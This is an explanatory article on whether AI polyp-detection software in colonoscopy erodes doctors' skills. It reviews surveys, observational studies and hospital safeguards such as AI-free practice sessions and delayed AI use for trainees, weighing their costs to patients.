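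In colonoscopy, software failures alone are a weak reason to worry about doctors losing skills. If the software failed in 2% of examinations and doctors' unassisted ADR had fallen by 6 percentage points, the average ADR would be only 0.12 points lower than with their skills intact, while using the software in the other 98% would raise the average by 4.9 points. An endoscopist without CADe can still do a somewhat less thorough examination or postpone it, whereas a patient may die during surgery if the surgeon cannot open the abdomen.

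Longer interruptions are a better reason. Doctors move to hospitals without the software, and hospitals can lose access to it. NICE may withdraw its permission during the four years or decide against routine use at the end, and it tells hospitals to consider this when negotiating contracts. Until health systems commit to CADe, doctors can't be sure they will always have it.

The software can also miss an adenoma without anyone noticing. In six trials that Bretthauer and colleagues cite, doctors missed 35 of every 100 adenomas without CADe and still missed 16 with it, though some of those 16 probably never appeared on the screen.

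Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 adenomas that appear on the screen and leaves ten for the doctor to find. If endoscopists behaved like the readers in the British mammography experiment, they would find about seven of those ten when searching independently but only four when relying on the software, so the total found would fall from 97 to 94. This loss is much smaller than the same weakness would cause with the software off, but it would affect every examination, even in a hospital where CADe never breaks down.

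At the debate that Tanner covered, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills doctors need to retain. In colonoscopy, the most important are exposing the whole lining and noticing what the software does not mark, because patients depend on both whether the AI is on or off. Spotting tiny polyps that the software marks reliably is less important to retain, as long as the software stays on.

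## What doctors report and what hospitals do to preserve skills

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (June 2026), cited in Lenharo's article on AI and skills, reports that 77% of American doctors and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The research firm Ipsos ran the survey from 11 to 14 March, using online panels of 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a reference work in which doctors look up clinical questions, so it may benefit if they distrust general-purpose chatbots.

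The printed question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", does not specify whose skills. The 77% would include doctors who feared for trainees' skills as well as those who feared for their own, so Lenharo's description of people worried about "losing their skills" goes further than the question. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) defined deskilling as growing over-reliance on AI that reduces clinicians' skills, which combines a habit with its supposed result. The report also doesn't explain which answers counted as "concerned".

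For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) asked physicians to rate, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that AI tools would lead to a loss of skills in themselves, in colleagues, and in current students and residents. The AMA percentages below are the shares of physicians who answered 4 or 5.

| Respondents | Whose skills | Concerned |
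|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer: 203 doctors | Not specified | 77% |
| Wolters Kluwer: 152 nurses | Not specified | 70% |
| AMA: 1,163 physicians | Their own | 28% |
| AMA: the same physicians | Their colleagues' | 40% |
| AMA: the same physicians | Students' and residents' | 70% |

The AMA's summary also gives a figure of 88%, which includes people who were only mildly concerned. Diagnostic Imaging reported another 2026 survey of clinicians, in which 39% were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills.

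These numbers come from doctors' own reports, not from tests of skill. Endoscopists rarely find out which adenomas they missed, so they could lose ability without noticing or worry about a loss that has not happened. The AMA's physicians worried more about their colleagues than about themselves, so they may have underestimated their own risk or overestimated their colleagues' risk. Both surveys also took place after the Polish study made headlines, and they covered AI in general, mostly tools for looking up research and writing notes.

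At the debate Tanner covered, Eric Poon said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Doctors may be uncomfortable because they have lost skills, or only because they know they have less help.

### Watching doctors work with AI

For *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* (Heinlein, 2026), two researchers watched eight colonoscopies in Germany in 2024, four with the AI system ENDO-AID at one clinic and four without AI at another. They talked with the doctors and nurses during the examinations. The study also included one- to two-hour interviews with seven gastroenterologists from four hospital departments and with one AI researcher.

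In one examination, the software drew a box around a patch of thickened tissue, and the specialist inspected it and took a sample. Heinlein warns that using the software did not typically go this smoothly. In a later examination, a specialist praised the software as "10 extra eyes", then switched it off a few minutes later because the boxes annoyed her. In another, a resident and a nurse could not decide whether a marked area was a polyp. They injected saline under it to bring out its outline, while the software drew boxes around the tissue and the syringe. A specialist eventually looked at the screen and said it was not a polyp.

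Heinlein describes three ways of working with the marks. Sometimes doctors let the software lead. One head of department said examinations now took longer because they had to biopsy everything the AI found. Sometimes doctors put their own judgment first. Another head of department had removed a growth that the software labelled benign, and the laboratory confirmed that removing it was right. At other times the marks interrupted the work. The same doctor could move between these ways of working within one examination.

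This kind of observation can reveal where studies misclassify examinations. If a doctor switches the software off halfway through, a study may still record the examination as AI-assisted. That would make the difference between assisted and unassisted detection look smaller than it is.

The interviews also support the idea that AI changes where doctors look. Experienced doctors described sweeping their gaze around the edges of the bowel wall. One specialist, who had worked for about six years without AI, said this habit came from training. A resident said that young doctors using AI "just stare into the centre" and wait for a box. If that is common, it could matter a great deal, because guiding endoscopists' gaze towards the edge of the screen raised their ADR in the trial described earlier.

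But the remark is one doctor's opinion of other doctors. Heinlein did not track anyone's eyes, compare doctors before and after they started using AI, or count the adenomas they missed. All the observed AI examinations were in one clinic, and three of the interviewed doctors were involved in AI research. The study suggests what to measure, but it cannot show how often doctors change their habits or whether the changes last when the AI is off.

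### Regular sessions without AI

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment, without waiting for such measurements. They have little evidence to guide them. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

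The most obvious safeguard is to have doctors work regularly without the software. This should counter lack of practice, and it might also stop them from getting into the habit of waiting for the software to draw a box. But patients in those sessions lose any benefit the software provides. If CADe raises a doctor's ADR by 5 percentage points, the doctor will find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 100 examined without it. In the Oslo simulation, screening without CADe led to roughly one extra cancer over ten years and about 57 fewer people sent for follow-up colonoscopies for every 900 people examined. The cancer figure is very uncertain, and the true number could be zero.

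Whether the sessions are worth it depends on how often the software would be missing anyway. Suppose a hospital sets aside a share *s* of examinations for practice, and the software is unavailable in a further share *v*. Let *g* be the gain in ADR with the software on and *l* the loss of unassisted skill that practice would prevent. The sessions raise the hospital's average ADR only if

*v* × *l* > *s* × *g*

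With a gain of 5 points from the software, a 6-point loss of skill and one examination in ten set aside for practice without it, the sessions give a net benefit only if the software is missing in more than about 8% of the other examinations. If it is missing in only 2%, the sessions lose 0.5 points and prevent a loss of 0.12. This assumes that practice prevents the whole loss of skill, which favours the sessions, but it leaves out the possibility that practice also helps doctors notice what the software misses when it is on.

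No study has compared doctors who had planned AI-free sessions with doctors who did not. The Polish study offers little support for such sessions. Its doctors did nearly half of the analysed examinations without AI after they began using it, so if their detection fell because of deskilling, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. If the fall had another cause, the study gives hospitals no reason to introduce the sessions. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unassisted detection did not decline overall, but nobody knows whether it would have declined if they had not alternated.

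Doctors could instead practise on recorded videos, as in the German eye-tracking experiment. No patient would go without the software, and the doctors could find out immediately what they had missed. But they would not practise steering the tube or exposing the bowel lining.

### Tracking each doctor's unassisted ADR

Tracking could reveal a loss of skill from any cause, including changes in attention or motivation, but it does not directly prevent one. It requires unassisted examinations, so it has the same disadvantage for patients as practice sessions, and hospitals also have to record when the software was on.

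The main difficulty is the small number of examinations. A doctor who does 500 colonoscopies a year, a tenth of them without AI, has only 50 from which to calculate an unassisted ADR. If the true rate is 28%, the measured rate could easily fall between 16% and 40% by chance. Detecting a 6-point fall with 80% power requires about 820 unassisted examinations in the baseline period and again afterwards. At 50 a year, this doctor would need more than 16 years after the baseline to reach that number.

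A hospital could get a useful answer much sooner by combining its doctors' results. If twenty doctors each did 50 unassisted examinations a year, the 1,000 results would be roughly enough to detect an average fall of 6 points, even after allowing for differences between doctors. The combined results would not show which doctors had got worse. The hospital would also need a baseline from before it adopted CADe, which hospitals already using it can get only from old records. No study seems to have tested whether showing doctors their unassisted rates helps to maintain those rates.

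### Judging before the AI does

Doctors who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's cannot simply adopt its answer, which addresses automation bias, and they get feedback when the two disagree. This is easy to arrange for X-rays because they are still images. In the closest test of this approach, radiology residents read X-rays before seeing the software's marks. The trial found no learning benefit, but it had only eight residents.

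In colonoscopy, the AI's box often appears on the screen before the doctor has decided anything. One solution is to examine the bowel once without the software and again with it, but a second withdrawal would add about nine minutes to each examination. Another is to delay the box. In the eye-tracking experiment, people working without AI took a median of about three seconds to respond to a polyp, so a three-second delay would let them respond first to perhaps half of the polyps. But the camera might have moved past a polyp before the box appeared. No trial seems to have tested how such a delay affects skill.

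The method is more practical with software that also labels the type of polyp. An endoscopist could say "adenoma" or "harmless" before the label appears, which would add a few seconds.

Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes DEFT-AI, a method for supervising trainees who use chatbots, from a review in the New England Journal of Medicine. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement. The method is partly meant to prevent "mis-skilling", in which trainees adopt the AI's errors. It takes supervisors' time, and there seems to be no trial of whether it improves trainees' later work without AI.

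Teaching doctors about AI is a less demanding option. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a British position statement on heart ultrasound, lists deskilling as a workforce concern and recommends education in data, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. This may help people catch the AI's mistakes, but it gives them no practice in working without AI. The trial in Pakistan also showed that physicians trained in AI can still be prone to automation bias.

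### Delaying AI in training

The worry for trainees is never-skilling, which means failing to develop a skill in the first place. Cottingham (2026) describes three ways a research team led by Nan Liu thinks this could happen. Trainees may never learn to reason because the AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust the AI and when to check it. Or they may stop monitoring their own reasoning and no longer notice when they are unsure.

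Delaying AI addresses the first problem but could worsen the second, because trainees who never use a tool cannot learn when it is unreliable. This is a good argument for the mixed approach that Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter proposed in JAMA on 14 October 2026. According to an AI-generated summary on Skai.gr, they want doctors to train both with and without AI and to learn to check its suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. *Tool or Teammate?* (Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) also discusses protecting time for practice without AI, and argues that accountability, not the AI's capability, should govern how it enters medical training.

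Some hospitals already restrict trainees' use of AI. Several of the German doctors told Heinlein that trainees were expected to work without it at certain stages, although some also thought AI was most useful to less experienced doctors. In September, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reported that the American hospital group Banner Health closely reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it. This could keep out tools that do too much of a trainee's thinking, but only if the reviewers can identify them.

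A policy of delaying trainees' use of CADe could lead to many missed adenomas. In the pooled trials of trainees and less experienced endoscopists, CADe raised the ADR by 6.9 percentage points. A trainee who did the first 500 colonoscopies without it might therefore find no adenoma in about 35 patients in whom the software would have helped to find one. A supervisor watching the screen would catch some of the missed adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues recommend the opposite policy.

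The evidence on learning with AI is mixed. In the small Kraków study, learning with CADe was followed by better unassisted detection. Lenharo describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic with the opposite result. Fifty-two software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%.

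That difference may reflect the type of tool. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* distinguishes AI that gives answers from AI that asks questions and gives feedback. CADe gives an answer about where to look, but the trainee still has to examine the spot and decide what it is.

### Acting now or waiting for evidence

The case for waiting is that the safeguards have definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits. The Norwegian trial did not confirm the Polish finding. Monnerat notes that direct causal evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees is lacking and calls the idea a risk model, "not a proven phenomenon". On this view, a hospital that withholds useful software now accepts missed adenomas to prevent a loss of skill that may not occur, and withholding the software may not prevent it.

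Others think hospitals should prepare before there is proof. Khozam (2026), in *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling*, argues that Britain's National Health Service needs a strategy for skill decay and should ask whether its staff can work safely without AI. Natali (2025) warns that health systems become more fragile as people forget how to work without AI. The tool can disappear without warning. Yousry (2026), in *Schooled by AI*, describes American residents in Uganda who lost their AI tool when the power went out.

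A loss of skill may also go unnoticed until doctors have to work without AI. Lenharo reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Forgetting a procedure is different from searching a screen less carefully, but the accountants' employer would have had trouble noticing the loss, as would a hospital that never tests its doctors without AI.

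The strongest case for acting early is for measuring how well doctors perform before the software arrives. A hospital can add practice sessions later if it finds a problem, but it can't collect this baseline afterward. Measuring it doesn't take the software away from anyone. There is also a case for caution with trainees, because the habits they form may last for years. The evidence is too weak to justify routinely withholding CADe from patients just so that experienced doctors who nearly always have it can practice without it.
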